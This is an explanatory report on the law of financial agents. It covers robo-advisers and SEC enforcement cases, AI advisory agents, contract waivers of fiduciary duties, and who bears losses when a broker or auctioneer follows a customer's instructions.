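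Pension Policy International's *Nearly half of UK adults expect to use targeted support* (2026) reports a KPMG survey in which 58% of UK adults had never sought professional advice on pensions or long-term savings, and 44% were confident that they would use the new targeted support service. At the start of the scheme, the FCA forecast that at least 18 million people would benefit from its rules over ten years. Firms can choose whether to offer targeted support, so a customer about to spend the household savings on options has no right to a better suggestion.

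## Robo-advisers that both advise and trade

A robo-adviser is an automated service that chooses a whole portfolio for the customer and makes the trades. A firm that offers targeted support, by contrast, suggests an investment and leaves the customer to decide whether to buy it. Because the firm behind a robo-adviser makes the investment decisions, it cannot argue, as Bear Stearns successfully did, that its job was only to place the customer's trades.

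### From a questionnaire to a portfolio

The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* describes the usual process. The customer fills in an online questionnaire about goals, income, other assets, risk tolerance and when they will need the money. Software uses the answers to pick a portfolio, often from a short list the firm designed in advance. Many firms use only exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold many shares or bonds and trade like a single share.

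ASIC's *Providing digital financial product advice to retail clients* (2016), a guide from Australia's financial regulator, gives the example of a customer with A$7,500 in savings. The robo-adviser tells the customer that it advises only on building a portfolio of ETFs, not on whether to repay debts or keep the money in cash. The customer accepts that limit and answers its questions. The invented scoring below shows how the next step might work and gives each answer 0 to 4 points.

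| Question | Customer's answer | Points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When will you need the money? | In about eight years | 3 |
| How secure is your income? | Fairly secure | 2 |
| How much do you have for emergencies? | Three months' expenses | 2 |
| What would you do if your investments fell by 20%? | Keep them | 2 |
| How much investing have you done? | None | 0 |

The customer's total score is 9 out of 20. Suppose the firm has three portfolios: a cautious one with 30% in shares for scores up to 7, a balanced one with 60% for scores from 8 to 14, and a growth one with 90% for higher scores. The customer gets the balanced portfolio, so the software puts A$4,500 into share funds and A$3,000 into bond funds.

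The software then rebalances the portfolio to keep it close to that mix. If the share funds fall by 30% and the bond funds do not change, shares make up only 51% of the portfolio. The software sells A$540 of bond funds and buys share funds to get back to 60%. It does this without asking, because the customer gave the firm discretion at the start. Some customers would be alarmed to find that they had bought more shares in a falling market.

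### Why the company is the adviser

*Are Robots Good Fiduciaries* (Ji, 2017) identifies the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 as the main federal statute on investment advice. The Act covers any person or company in the business of giving such advice for pay. The company behind a robo-adviser decides what to ask clients, which answers lead to which portfolio, and what to charge. The company is therefore the adviser and the software is its tool, even if none of its staff ever speaks to the client.

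In 2017 the SEC confirmed that robo-advisers registered under the Investment Advisers Act owe the same fiduciary duties as other registered advisers. They must act in the client's best interests, give only suitable advice and disclose all material facts. A firm can limit the service it offers, though how far a contract can waive the duties themselves is a separate question.

### The SEC staff's 2017 guidance

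The SEC's staff suggested how robo-advisers might meet these duties in guidance reprinted in Morgan Lewis' *Investment Adviser Perspectives* (2017). Dechert's *SEC Staff Issues Guidance Update and Investor Bulletin on “Robo-Advisers”* (2017) points out that the staff's suggestions, unlike the duties themselves, are not binding.

On disclosure, the staff wanted clients to know how the service works before they sign up. A firm should consider telling them:

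- that an algorithm manages the account, what it assumes, and that it may rebalance regardless of market conditions
- when the firm might override the algorithm, for example by halting trading in a crisis
- whether another company built the algorithm, and whether that company earns fees from the products it selects
- how much human supervision there is, since staff may oversee the algorithm without watching each account
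- whether the questionnaire is the only information the firm uses, and when to update the answers.

Firms should also avoid suggesting that they offer a full financial plan if they ignore the client's taxes or debts. The staff suggested pop-up boxes for the most important points, because clients may not read dense documents and may have nobody to ask.

The staff found that some firms based a portfolio on little more than a client's age, income and goals. Some questionnaires gave clients no room to explain an answer, and some firms had no way to ask a follow-up question. The staff asked firms to consider whether their questions produced enough information to conclude that the advice suited the client, but it did not set a list of required questions.

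A client might say both that they cannot afford any loss and that they want the highest possible growth. The staff suggested that the questionnaire alert the client to the contradiction, or that the system flag it for someone at the firm to follow up.

Many firms also let clients reject the recommended portfolio and pick another. If the customer with A$7,500 chose the growth portfolio, the firm would follow the staff's suggestion by explaining why the balanced one might fit better, perhaps in a pop-up box that points out the mismatch. The firm could then do as the customer asked. UK pension advisers must do more before they help an insistent client, but a lighter process is reasonable here because the customer can switch back later and the portfolios on offer are usually all diversified. The warning would work better if it used the customer's own answers, such as "you said you would sell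 after a 20% fall, and this portfolio could fall by 40%".

### Who answers for the algorithm in Europe and Australia

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national regulators, broadened its suitability guidelines to cover automated advice. ESMA (2022) defines robo-advice to include portfolio management and semi-automated systems. Under ESMA's *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements*, firms should tell clients clearly that assessing suitability is the firm's responsibility. A firm therefore cannot treat a client's answers to its questions as the client's own decision about what is suitable.

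In Australia, if no individual gives the advice, statute places the duty to act in the client's best interests on the person, usually a company, that offers the advice through a computer program. According to ASIC, the firm still has this duty if it pays a technology company to build the algorithm. The firm needs a licence and is responsible to clients, but the technology company doesn't need one because it isn't advising them.

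Someone at the firm must understand the "rationale, risks and rules" behind the algorithm, though no one there needs to understand the computer code. At least one manager must meet the training standards for human advisers. ASIC also expects the firm to test the algorithm before launch and regularly afterwards, keep records of changes for seven years, have a qualified person review a sample of the advice, and be able to suspend the service if an error is likely to cost clients money.

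ASIC is firmer than the SEC's staff about customers the tool does not suit. If a client's answers conflict, ASIC says the firm should let the client correct them, contact the client, or turn the client away. A firm whose advice does not cover mortgages should ask whether clients want advice about repaying one, and turn away those who say yes. ASIC is more likely to investigate a tool that gives every customer advice, which is a useful test of whether the screening works.

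One flaw in an algorithm can harm thousands of clients at once, and ASIC warns that an insurer may treat all their losses as a single claim. If 5,000 clients each lost A$1,000 and the firm's policy paid at most A$2 million per claim, the firm would have to pay the other A$3 million itself. Money Management, an Australian trade publication, quotes lawyers who say the firm might be able to recover money from the algorithm's developer, depending on the contract between them and the cause of the error. The client can still claim against the firm without first working out who made the mistake.

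### Which failures the SEC has punished

The SEC brought its first two cases against robo-advisers in 2018. The table includes those and three later ones. All five firms settled.

| Year | Firm | Main failure | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | Wealthfront | Said it monitored accounts for trades that could undermine a tax-saving strategy, but did not | $250,000 |
| 2018 | Hedgeable | Advertised its performance using under 4% of client accounts, which had above-average returns | $80,000 |
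| 2022 | Schwab | Did not tell clients that large cash holdings would probably reduce their returns | $187 million |
| 2023 | Betterment | Misdescribed a tax-saving service that was not working as promised | $9 million |
| 2026 | Ally Invest | Did not properly disclose its interest in holding clients' money in cash | $500,000 |

Schwab advertised its robo-adviser as free of advisory and hidden fees. It moved the cash in clients' portfolios to its own bank, which lent the money out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients. Schwab told clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" set the amount of cash. Its own analysis showed that under most market conditions the cash would lower clients' returns without lowering their risk, according to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees*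 (2022). Schwab paid about $52 million in profits and interest and a $135 million penalty, all of which went to the clients.

Six days before the SEC's order, a federal judge in California dismissed a class action accusing Schwab of breaching its fiduciary duties over the same product (ThinkAdvisor, 2022). The clients therefore depended on the SEC for compensation.

Ally's case in March 2026 was similar. Its default account charged no advisory fee but kept 30% of each client's money in cash, partly to earn revenue for related companies, as Manatt's *Ally Invest Settlement Signals Continued SEC Scrutiny of “No-Fee” Robo-Advisors* explains. A household with $200,000 in the account would hold $60,000 in cash. If the bank earned two percentage points more on that cash than it paid the household, it would make $1,200 a year.

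Betterment's software did less than the firm had promised. It scanned accounts for investments that had lost value, sold them to reduce the client's tax bill and bought similar ones. From 2016 to 2019 it scanned every other day instead of daily, and Betterment didn't tell clients about the change. Financial Planning reports that this cost clients $1.9 million in tax benefits and that two coding errors cost about 700 accounts another $1 million, or roughly $1,400 each. The SEC (2023), which also counted losses from an undisclosed programming constraint, put the total at about $4 million across more than 25,000 accounts.

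The main charge in each of the five cases concerned what the firm told clients or left out. None of these charges required proof that a questionnaire was too short or that a portfolio was wrong for a particular customer. False statements are easier to prove than unsuitable advice, so the cases do not show that the advice was good. Seward & Kissel's *SEC Division of Examinations Staff Issues Risk Alert for Advisers* reports that nearly all the robo-advisers the SEC examined before a 2021 alert received letters listing deficiencies. Such letters are common after SEC examinations, but they suggest that problems went well beyond the firms the SEC penalised.

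### Can a short questionnaire be enough?

Critics doubt that a firm can learn enough about a client from a few online answers. Firstlinks, an Australian investment newsletter, describes a report in which FINRA, the US brokerage regulator, questioned whether a handful of questions could measure how much risk a person will accept. Some firms asked only one. In the invented example above, changing one answer from "keep them" to "sell everything", which scores 0 points, would cut the total score to 7 and halve the proportion of the portfolio held in shares. People who have never lived through a market crash can only guess which they would do.

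Comparisons between firms add to the doubt. Morningstar, an investment research company, submitted two client profiles to several robo-advisers and got sharply different portfolios, ThinkAdvisor (2023) reports. Better Finance, a European investors' association, found in its *Robo advice 2021 Report* (2021) that the portfolios offered to one older investor ranged from low risk to 9 on a 10-point scale. Expected growth for a younger investor ranged from 1.90% to 11.69% a year. It is hard to believe that the safest and riskiest portfolios both suited the older investor, even though human advisers also disagree and firms may forecast the same assets differently.

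Defenders of robo-advisers reply that the law requires sufficient information, not a minimum number of questions, as the National Law Review notes. A service that only builds a fund portfolio needs less information than one that plans a client's whole financial life. Dechert adds that many of the SEC staff's concerns apply equally to human advisers, and worries that automated advice could face tougher standards just because it leaves an audit trail, which a human adviser's reasoning does not. Another argument is that for many people the alternative to a short questionnaire was no advice at all. ASIC reported in 2016 that only about 20% of Australian adults sought personal advice.

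These replies justify a short questionnaire, but it should still include any question that could show the service is wrong for the customer. Suppose the customer with A$7,500 owes the same amount on a credit card at 20% interest. Paying off the card would save about A$1,500 a year, far more than a balanced portfolio could be expected to earn. If the firm only states that its tool does not consider debt, the customer has to notice the problem alone. A question about expensive debts takes a few seconds and lets the firm turn the customer away.

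### What carries over to AI agents

Some firms are already extending the robo-adviser model with more capable AI. *M1 Advisor bets AI can serve clients wealth managers turn away* (Cohen, 2026) describes an AI adviser that an SEC-registered firm launched in October 2026. The firm employs no human financial advisers and advises on more than $1 billion. The service will charge no advisory fee through 2027, and after the Schwab and Ally cases, the firm has good reason to explain how else it makes money. The firm is still the adviser when a more capable AI system replaces the questionnaire.

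The practice of keeping a record of the client's profile also carries over to AI agents that run on language models, the systems behind chatbots. These agents could improve the record by asking what a client meant and following up on contradictions, which many questionnaires could not do. But the firm then has more information to act on. If a client mentions midway through a long conversation that they have lost their job, the firm will struggle to argue that it had no reason to know.

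Advice from a language model is harder to test than advice based on a fixed questionnaire. Five questions with five possible answers each give 3,125 combinations, so a firm can check the portfolio for every one. Clients can phrase a request to a language model in countless ways, and the same request can get different answers on different days, so the firm has to test a sample. If reviewers find no harmful advice in 3,000 conversations, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%, provided that the sample resembles real use. Among a million clients, that could still mean almost 1,000 people who get harmful advice. It is also unclear how a firm would meet ASIC's expectation that it understand the rules behind the algorithm, because a language model does not work from a written set of rules.

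The robo-adviser's fixed menu of portfolios is the feature that carries over least well to AI agents. A customer of an ordinary robo-adviser cannot order it to spend the household savings on options, because its portfolios do not include them. The firm has ruled out the most ruinous choices in advance, so it seldom has to decide between obeying and warning. An AI agent that can place any trade a brokerage allows has no such protection unless someone builds it in, so the older questions about when to obey a harmful instruction and when to warn apply again.

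There may also be no single company responsible for both the advice and the trades. Someone can get an investment plan from a general-purpose chatbot and then place the orders with an execution-only broker, or connect an AI agent to a brokerage account. Professional Adviser (2026) reports that Jessica Rusu, a member of the FCA's board, warned in October that the boundary between regulated and unregulated AI financial advice was blurring.

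The Mills Review, which the FCA commissioned and published in July 2026, proposed no rules specifically for AI. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Advice Without an Adviser* that the review relied on existing rules, including the Consumer Duty and the regime that makes senior managers personally accountable. Brinsa also reports that 11 million UK adults are open to AI that makes financial decisions within limits they set. Sanders (2026) reports in *‘An essential guiding light for firms’* that industry experts broadly welcomed the review. Relying on existing rules makes sense for authorised firms that use AI, because they already answer for their advice. It gives much less protection to a customer who takes a chatbot's plan to an execution-only broker, because the chatbot's provider may not be authorised and the broker has recommended nothing.

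## Contract terms that give up protection

Signed disclaimers helped Bear Stearns defeat Kwiatkowski's claim but did not protect Carey from Adams's. Such terms can protect a firm in three ways, and the law treats each differently.

| What the term does | How a broker might word it | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defines a narrow job | "We place your orders and do not give advice" | The broker never takes on a duty to advise |
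| Records consent to a particular breach | "You agree that we may sell you these options from our own holdings" | A sale that would have been disloyal is allowed |
| Excludes liability | "We are not liable for losses caused by our negligence" | The broker has broken a duty, but the customer cannot recover the loss |

### Consent to a disloyal act

Section 8.06 of the American Law Institute's third Restatement sets the conditions for consent. The agent must act in good faith, deal fairly with the principal, and disclose all material facts that it knows or should know would reasonably affect the principal's judgment. The principal can decline to hear facts or say that he or she already knows them. The consent must concern a specific transaction, or a specified type of transaction that could reasonably be expected in the ordinary course of the agency.

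Suppose the broker who receives the savings order owns some of the same options and wants to sell them to the customer. The broker must disclose this and anything else that would affect the customer's decision, such as having bought the options that morning for half the price. A line in the account agreement accepting "all conflicts of interest" would not be enough, because it doesn't identify a specific transaction or type of transaction.

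DeMott stresses that consent is a matter of historical fact. Agents who never asked for consent cannot defend themselves by showing that the principal would have agreed, or even that the principal made money. Otherwise agents would be tempted to act disloyally and hope that things turned out well.

Courts sometimes infer consent from the way a market works. In *Gentieu v. Tony Stone/Images Chicago* (2003), a photographer who specialised in babies sued her picture agency for taking on other baby photographers. She lost because such agencies need to offer their customers a choice of pictures and she knew this when she joined. But implied consent is narrow. DeMott quotes an example from assault law in which someone who agrees to a fist fight has not agreed to have a finger bitten off.

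Section 8.06 applies only to duties of loyalty, such as a broker's duty not to profit secretly from a customer's order. The parties can adjust the duty of care in section 8.08 by ordinary agreement, without the disclosure and specific consent that section 8.06 requires. A duty to warn usually rests on the duty of care, so a broker who wants to stop giving warnings may need only a clear term in the account agreement, unless a regulator forbids it.

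DeMott justifies the stricter rule for loyalty by pointing out that most principals expect loyalty and are vulnerable to an agent who betrays them. Customers can also compare levels of service and choose to pay for less, but they cannot put a price on a betrayal they don't know about. However, a customer about to spend the household savings on options may need a warning more than protection from a broker's small hidden profit.

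### Agreement about what the job covers

DeMott contrasts consent with agreement, by which the principal and agent settle the scope of the job. An agreement can be general, and it can bind a principal who does not know all the material facts. The agent's fiduciary duty does not cover actions outside the agreed job, and the agent needs no consent for them. For example, a broker may lend a customer money to buy shares. If the collateral runs low and the broker sells the shares under the account agreement, it is acting as a lender. It can sell even at a bad time for the customer.

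A broadly worded consignment agreement can remove an auction house's duties to obey and inform the seller. In *Reale v. Sotheby's* (2000), a collector said he had told the auction house to keep a coin expert he loathed out of his sale. Sotheby's consulted the expert anyway, without telling the collector. The agreement gave Sotheby's "complete discretion" over which experts to use, so the court held that it did not have to follow the instruction or disclose that it had ignored it.

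*Kohler v. Leslie Hindman* (1996) involved a painting that the auction house believed was by Théodore Rousseau. A collector had doubts, so the house promised him, without telling the owners, that he could return the painting if an expert later rejected the attribution. He won the auction and returned the painting after an expert concluded that other people had painted it. The owners' agreement let the house cancel a sale if it decided, in its "sole discretion", that the sale had exposed the house or the owners to liability over authenticity. The court held that this power let the house promise a cancellation in advance, and that the house did not have to tell the owners about the promise.

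The result is hard to accept because the owners, had they known about the promise, might have withdrawn the painting before a failed sale damaged its reputation. The court treated the right to cancel as outside the agency, so the general words "sole discretion" had an effect that a general consent could not have had under section 8.06. DeMott calls using agreements to narrow the duty of loyalty "more controversial" than using them to adjust how an agent performs the job.

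A firm can also design a service so that no agency arises. In *Johnson v. Priceline.com* (2013), customers bid for hotel rooms, and Priceline kept the difference between each accepted bid and the lower rate it could get. The court held that Priceline was not their agent and could keep the money without telling them. After bidding, customers had no control over how Priceline obtained the room, and the deal went through almost instantly. A service that trades for hours while the customer can stop it or change its orders looks much more like an agent.

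### What an investment adviser's client cannot waive

Federal law limits these techniques for investment advisers, including robo-advisers. The SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019) explains that an adviser and client can shape the fiduciary duty by agreement but cannot waive it. An adviser who sells a single financial plan for a one-time fee does not have to monitor the client's investments afterwards. But the adviser cannot include a term saying that it is not a fiduciary, that the client accepts all conflicts of interest, or that the client gives up a specific obligation under the Advisers Act. Such terms are inconsistent with the Act even if the client is a sophisticated institution.

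The SEC's draft had said more broadly that advisers could not "disclose or negotiate away" the duty. A bar association committee objected that this cast doubt on whether the parties could define the adviser's services at all, so the SEC changed the wording and listed examples of forbidden waivers. The final version still requires full and fair disclosure and informed consent when the parties shape the relationship. That requirement is stricter than the rule in the auction cases, where a general agreement bound owners who did not know important facts.

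The SEC also addressed "hedge clauses", which purport to limit an adviser's liability. A client who reads one may wrongly conclude that they have no claim. The SEC sees few, if any, circumstances in which an adviser could properly use a clause that purports to remove claims a retail client cannot legally waive. Adding that the client keeps any non-waivable rights does not generally solve the problem. For institutional clients, whether the clause is proper depends on the facts.

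### The FamilyWealth case

The SEC applied this reasoning to two firms with the same parent company in *In the Matter of FamilyWealth Advisers, LLC and FamilyWealth Asset Management, LLC* (2026). Together, the firms managed about $527 million, mostly for retail clients. Their standard agreement made them liable only for serious misconduct such as gross negligence or bad faith, so it appeared to rule out claims for ordinary carelessness. It also stated that clients kept their rights under securities law.

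Another clause required clients to indemnify the firms against losses and claims arising from the firms' own negligence, legal violations or even intentional misconduct. Under a literal reading, a client who won $50,000 in damages for the firms' negligence would have had to pay it back.

The firms' compliance manuals prohibited hedge clauses. After an SEC examination, the firms removed the indemnity language in spring 2024 but kept the two clauses limiting their liability. They also left existing clients on the old agreements. They did not correct the agreement and send it to all clients until December 2024.

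The firms settled without admitting or denying the findings. InvestmentNews' *SEC fines advisors $150K for contracts contradicting their compliance manuals* reports a combined penalty of $150,000, of which one firm paid $85,000. The order also covered their custody of client money and their claimed right to transfer contracts without clients' consent, so it does not show how much the SEC would have fined them for the hedge clauses alone.

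McDermott's *SEC targets investment advisory agreements with latest settlement* points out that the SEC did not contend that the clauses had misled anyone. That is a reasonable criticism if the penalty is meant to match the harm, but the harm would be hard to find because clients who believe they have no claim are unlikely to complain or see a lawyer. The line preserving clients' rights under securities law would have helped only those who knew what those rights were.

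In a 2022 settlement, the SEC (2022) also penalised another adviser, Comprehensive Capital Management, partly over a hedge clause. Stradley Ronon (2024) describes a later settlement that also covered clauses in the governing agreements of private funds, whose investors are often more experienced.

### Springwell and the Russian bonds

English courts have given experienced investors more freedom to sign away claims. The leading example is the Court of Appeal's *Springwell Navigation Corporation v JP Morgan Chase Bank & Ors* (2010). Springwell invested the spare profits of the Polemises, a Greek shipping family. Between 1996 and 1998, Chase sold it notes linked to short-term Russian government bonds in 42 transactions. When Russia suspended payments on the bonds and the rouble collapsed in August 1998, Springwell still held 11 of the notes, which had cost it $87.8 million.

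Adamandios Polemis made Springwell's investment decisions and spoke regularly to Justin Atkinson, a Chase salesman. Atkinson called the notes "conservative" in some of the nearly 1,000 recorded calls in evidence. Springwell claimed more than $700 million over its whole portfolio, alleging that Chase had been its investment adviser. After a 68-day trial, Mrs Justice Gloster found that Atkinson had made recommendations, but only as a trader talking to a buyer. She held that Chase had no general duty to advise, and that the signed documents would have ruled out such a duty anyway.

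The appeal on this part of the case was narrower and concerned what Atkinson had said about the notes. Springwell had signed letters saying that it was a sophisticated investor and made its decisions without relying on the bank. Under the terms of the notes, Springwell also acknowledged that Chase had made no representation about whether buying them was advisable.

Springwell argued that these acknowledgements could not bind it if Atkinson had in fact made such statements. Lord Justice Aikens disagreed. Under the rule lawyers call "contractual estoppel", people who agree to deal with each other on the basis that something is true cannot later deny it, even if both knew it was false. Aikens compared this to a shipowner guaranteeing a ship's nationality in an insurance contract, where the statement is treated as true even if the owner knows it is wrong and the insurer suspects it. He thought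 such terms were commercially useful because both sides then know the basis on which they are dealing.

Chase would have won without this argument, because the court had already decided that Atkinson's remarks were opinions and that Polemis understood the risks. Gloster had also found that further warnings would not have changed what he bought. The court still ruled on the documents at length because the issue was of general importance. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Springwell a source of relief for financial institutions* (2011) places the case in a series in which sophisticated investors struggled to recover their losses from banks.

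### The widow and the unroadworthy car

Springwell relied on *Lowe v Lombank*, an older case about a 65-year-old widow who agreed to buy a car on hire purchase. The salesman told her it was perfect, or nearly so. She signed a form without reading it or seeing the car. The form acknowledged that she had examined the car and had not told the finance company what she needed it for. The car was not roadworthy, and she won her claim for damages.

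In that case the court said that calling a false statement about the past an "agreement" could not turn it into a binding promise. Aikens held that those remarks were not necessary to the decision. In his view, the widow won because of a 1938 statute rather than any general rule against signing false statements. The statute protected hire-purchase customers unless the seller had drawn their attention to the exclusion and made its effect clear.

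Statute also limits contractual estoppel by requiring a firm to show that any term excluding liability for a misrepresentation is reasonable. A firm cannot always avoid this test by writing that it made no representation. Aikens quoted another judge's example of a seller who tells "the man in the street" that a car is perfect and then gets him to agree that nobody said anything about it. For this reason, Aikens was inclined to treat some of Chase's terms as exclusions. But he agreed with Gloster that they were reasonable for an investor like Polemis, who had read the first letter and understood its effect. The terms that only set out the basis on which Chase would deal did not have to pass the test.

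A beginner who signed the same documents to buy options would have a much better argument that the exclusions were unreasonable.

### Controls for consumers in the UK

Consumers now have broader protection. Under section 62 of the *Consumer Rights Act 2015*, an unfair term does not bind them. A term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance between the parties' rights and obligations to the consumer's detriment. The Act's official notes explain that courts should consider the rest of the contract and the circumstances when the consumer agreed to the term. According to the government's guide *How to write fair contracts*, businesses that use unfair terms may also face penalties.

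Terms that set the price or define the main subject of the contract are partly exempt from review for fairness. The FCA's *UNFCOG 1.3 The CRA* explains that the FCA can fully review such terms only if they are not both transparent and prominent, although the exemption does not cover certain terms that the Act lists as potentially unfair. A broker that only places orders will therefore probably avoid a full review of the term saying so if it states the term clearly on its sign-up page, but probably not if it puts the term on page 30.

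The FCA's *COBS 2.1 Acting honestly, fairly and professionally* also bans financial firms from excluding or restricting any duty or liability they have to a client under the regulatory system, or relying on a term that would do so. For other duties to retail clients, such as a duty of care under the general law, a firm should use an exclusion only if doing so is honest, fair and professional. Mortgage firms have had a similar rule since 2004.

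The ban protects only the duties a firm has, so a firm can still get much of the effect of a banned exclusion by describing its job narrowly, as Carey did with Adams. The best safeguard is to check whether the description is true. If a broker's staff telephone a customer every week with share tips, a term stating that the firm gives no advice does not describe the service. That term should not bind a retail customer, although it might have bound Polemis.

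### Should customers be able to waive protection?

The argument for letting customers waive warnings starts with the broker's duty to obey. A competent adult can order a broker to spend $200,000 on options that will probably expire worthless, so it seems odd not to let the same person skip a two-minute warning. Experienced investors like Polemis and Kwiatkowski would have gained little from more warnings, and may reasonably object to paying for them.

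Lower prices are another reason. The SEC's interpretation supports a variety of services because variety lets investors choose what they receive and how they pay. Suppose a broker with 100,000 customers spends £2 million a year on warnings, or £20 per customer. Only 2,000 of them place an order that a warning might change, so the other 98,000 pay for something they do not need. But if one in ten of those 2,000 heeds the warning, the warnings cost £10,000 for each customer who changes course, and they are worth having if those customers avoid an average loss of more than £10,000. Macfarlanes' *All may be fair in love and war* (2015) reports that UK guidance tells firms not to assume that a low price makes up for an unfair term.

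The argument from price also depends on customers knowing what they are giving up. The widow in *Lowe* had not read her form, and Infinity's finance director had read the warning about "average" without understanding it. Customers who do not read or understand the terms cannot choose a broker by its terms, so brokers have little reason to compete on them.

Even a customer who understands a waiver and has a lawyer may have no real choice about signing it. DeMott describes *Finn v. Prudential-Bache* (1987), in which a broker had probably defrauded inexperienced clients and left their account more than $500,000 in debt. His firm threatened to liquidate the account immediately unless they gave up all their claims, including those for fraud. The majority of the appeals court emphasised that the clients had a lawyer when they signed. The dissenting judge thought the evidence did not show when they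 should have stopped treating the firm as their trusted adviser.

Temporary impulses are harder to deal with, because agency law gives priority to what the principal wants now. A customer who has told the broker to wait a day before placing any options order can still cancel that instruction when excited by a tip. If the customer can waive the delay with one click, the protection is lost just when it is most useful. A compulsory delay would help, but it could also make an experienced trader miss a good price.

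Section 8.06 requires consent to disloyal acts to be specific, and the same requirement would also work well for waivers of warnings. Customers cannot judge what a warning is worth until they have heard it, so a blanket waiver signed when they open an account is weak evidence that they want to do without one. Suppose a customer has been told that an option can expire worthless and has explained the risk in his or her own words, as UK insistent clients do where possible. That customer could then waive the warning for similar trades. The waiver should not extend to a very different order, because someone who has skipped the warning on a series of £500 trades has not decided to do without it when the household savings are at stake.

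## Who bears the loss when an agent obeys

If no contract term settles who pays for the harm an instruction causes, the general law does. It treats harm to third parties very differently from harm to the principal who gave the instruction.

### The auctioneer and the cattle

The classic case on claims by outsiders is *Adamson v Jarvis* (1827). According to isurv's *Adamson v Jarvis*, a case summary for surveyors, Jarvis asked Adamson, an auctioneer, to sell some cattle and other goods that Jarvis claimed to own. Adamson believed him and sold them. The true owner then sued Adamson and won £1,195, and Adamson spent another £500 defending himself.

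Adamson was liable for conversion, which means dealing with someone else's goods in a way that denies the owner's rights. An honest mistake is no defence, and the owner had lost the cattle whether or not Adamson knew that Jarvis had no right to sell them. Jarvis's instructions were no defence either, because Jarvis could not give Adamson a right he did not have.

But Adamson could make Jarvis repay him. The court held that someone who does an unlawful act at another's request, without knowing it is unlawful, is entitled to an indemnity from the person who requested it. If the indemnity covered both sums, Jarvis owed £1,695. An auctioneer who knew that the cattle belonged to someone else could not have claimed an indemnity.

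A North Carolina court that followed the case, in a decision archived by the Caselaw Access Project, explained why the indemnity is necessary. The injured person can sue either the agent or the principal. If the agent were sued and could not recover from the principal, the agent would bear the whole loss despite having only done as asked. The court therefore read into the agency a promise by the principal to cover the legal consequences of the sale.

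The indemnity is worth only as much as the principal can pay. If Jarvis had spent the proceeds and gone bankrupt, Adamson would have borne the loss. An auctioneer therefore has good reason to ask for proof of ownership before the sale.

### The modern rules on outsiders

Under section 7.01 of the third Restatement, agents are liable to outsiders for their own torts (civil wrongs such as negligence, fraud and conversion), even when they act with the principal's authority. This does not cover every harm that follows from an order; for example, a broker who buys shares for a customer does not wrong a seller who later regrets the sale.

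The principal may also be liable. Open Casebook explains that a principal is liable for torts an agent commits within the scope of the agency. A textbook from Lumen Learning adds that principals are directly liable if they ordered the wrongful act or knew that carrying out their instructions would harm someone.

As between the two of them, section 8.14 requires the principal to indemnify the agent as their contract provides. Unless they have agreed otherwise, the principal must also cover:

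- payments the agent had authority to make
- payments that benefited the principal, unless the agent was meddling
- losses that the principal should fairly bear in view of their relationship.

The last category is vague. Dalley, in *A Theory of Agency Law* (2011), says that industry custom helps define it. She distinguishes the costs of the principal's business from the costs of being an agent, such as commuting, work clothes and a law degree, which the agent pays.

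Agents also lose the indemnity if the loss was their own fault or they went beyond their instructions. In a 1921 decision in the New Zealand Law Reports, an agent who bought goods that did not match the description ordered had no right to indemnity. In an Illinois decision on case.law, auctioneers said that a barrel had been included in their sale by mistake. The court said that, if so, they had exceeded their authority and were liable to the buyer for implying that they could sell it.

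Dalley argues that the principal owes the indemnity because it chose to use an agent. The principal takes the profits of the business that the agent carries on, so it should also bear the foreseeable costs. On this view, Jarvis could not keep the price of the cattle and leave Adamson to bear the cost of the lawsuit.

### Why the principal keeps a loss from a bad order

By the same reasoning, the principal bears the losses from a trade that the agent carried out properly. If the customer's $200,000 of options had soared, the customer would have kept the whole gain, and the broker would have earned only a commission. The broker has not breached a duty merely because the options expire worthless. If the broker has already paid for them and the customer refuses to pay, the broker can recover the money under section 8.14, however foolish the order was.

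An agent who disobeys takes on a different risk. Suppose the options cost $200,000 and have a 10% chance of paying $1 million, and otherwise pay nothing. They are worth $100,000 on average, so the broker is right to think them a bad buy. The broker says nothing and does not place the order.

| | Options would have expired worthless (90%) | Options would have paid $1 million (10%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
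| Broker obeys | Customer loses $200,000 and has no claim | Customer gains $800,000 |
| Broker secretly does nothing | Customer keeps $200,000 and has no loss to claim | Customer keeps $200,000 and can claim the missing $800,000 |

The broker's expected liability is $80,000 for a decision that spares the customer an average loss of $100,000. These figures assume that the customer would have held the options to the end. Good intentions would not reduce the claim, just as they do not excuse a company officer who ignores the board.

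An agent who buys something other than what the principal ordered is in a similar position. If the purchase does well, the principal can ratify it (adopt it afterwards) and keep the profit. If it does badly, the principal can usually refuse it and leave the agent with the loss.

These rules are hard on a well-meaning agent, but softer ones would let agents risk other people's money on their own judgment. Warning the customer, declining the order or resigning openly is usually much safer.

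### When the agent's information was wrong

An agent who follows an order exactly can still be liable if the principal gave it because of something the agent got wrong. The leading English authority on how much the agent must then pay is the House of Lords' decision in *South Australian Asset Management Corporation v York Montague Ltd* (1996), known as SAAMCO. The case concerned property valuers, but courts also apply it to other professionals.

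Suppose a valuer carelessly values a property at 100 when it is worth 80. A lender relies on the figure and lends 70, though it would have lent nothing had it known the true value. The borrower defaults after the market has fallen, and the lender gets back only 40. Ignoring interest and costs, its loss is 30.

The Court of Appeal would have made the valuer pay all 30, because without the careless valuation there would have been no loan. The valuers replied that they had estimated the price on one date and had not taken on "the role of a prophet". The House of Lords agreed. Lord Hoffmann held that a court must decide what kind of loss the duty covers before it calculates damages.

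The valuer had promised information about the property, and the lender had used it, along with much that the valuer did not know, to decide whether to lend. The valuer is therefore liable only for the consequences of the information being wrong. If the property had been worth 100, the lender would have had another 20 of security. The valuer pays that 20, and the lender bears the other 10, which it would have lost in the falling market anyway.

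If the valuer had also advised on whether to make the loan, the valuer would have borne the whole loss, according to The Lawyer's *The top 10 cases of 1996*. The table compares the two roles at different sale prices.

| Lender gets back | Lender's loss | Valuer who gave only information pays | Valuer who advised on the loan pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 40 | 30 | 20 | 30 |
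| 20 | 50 | 20 | 50 |

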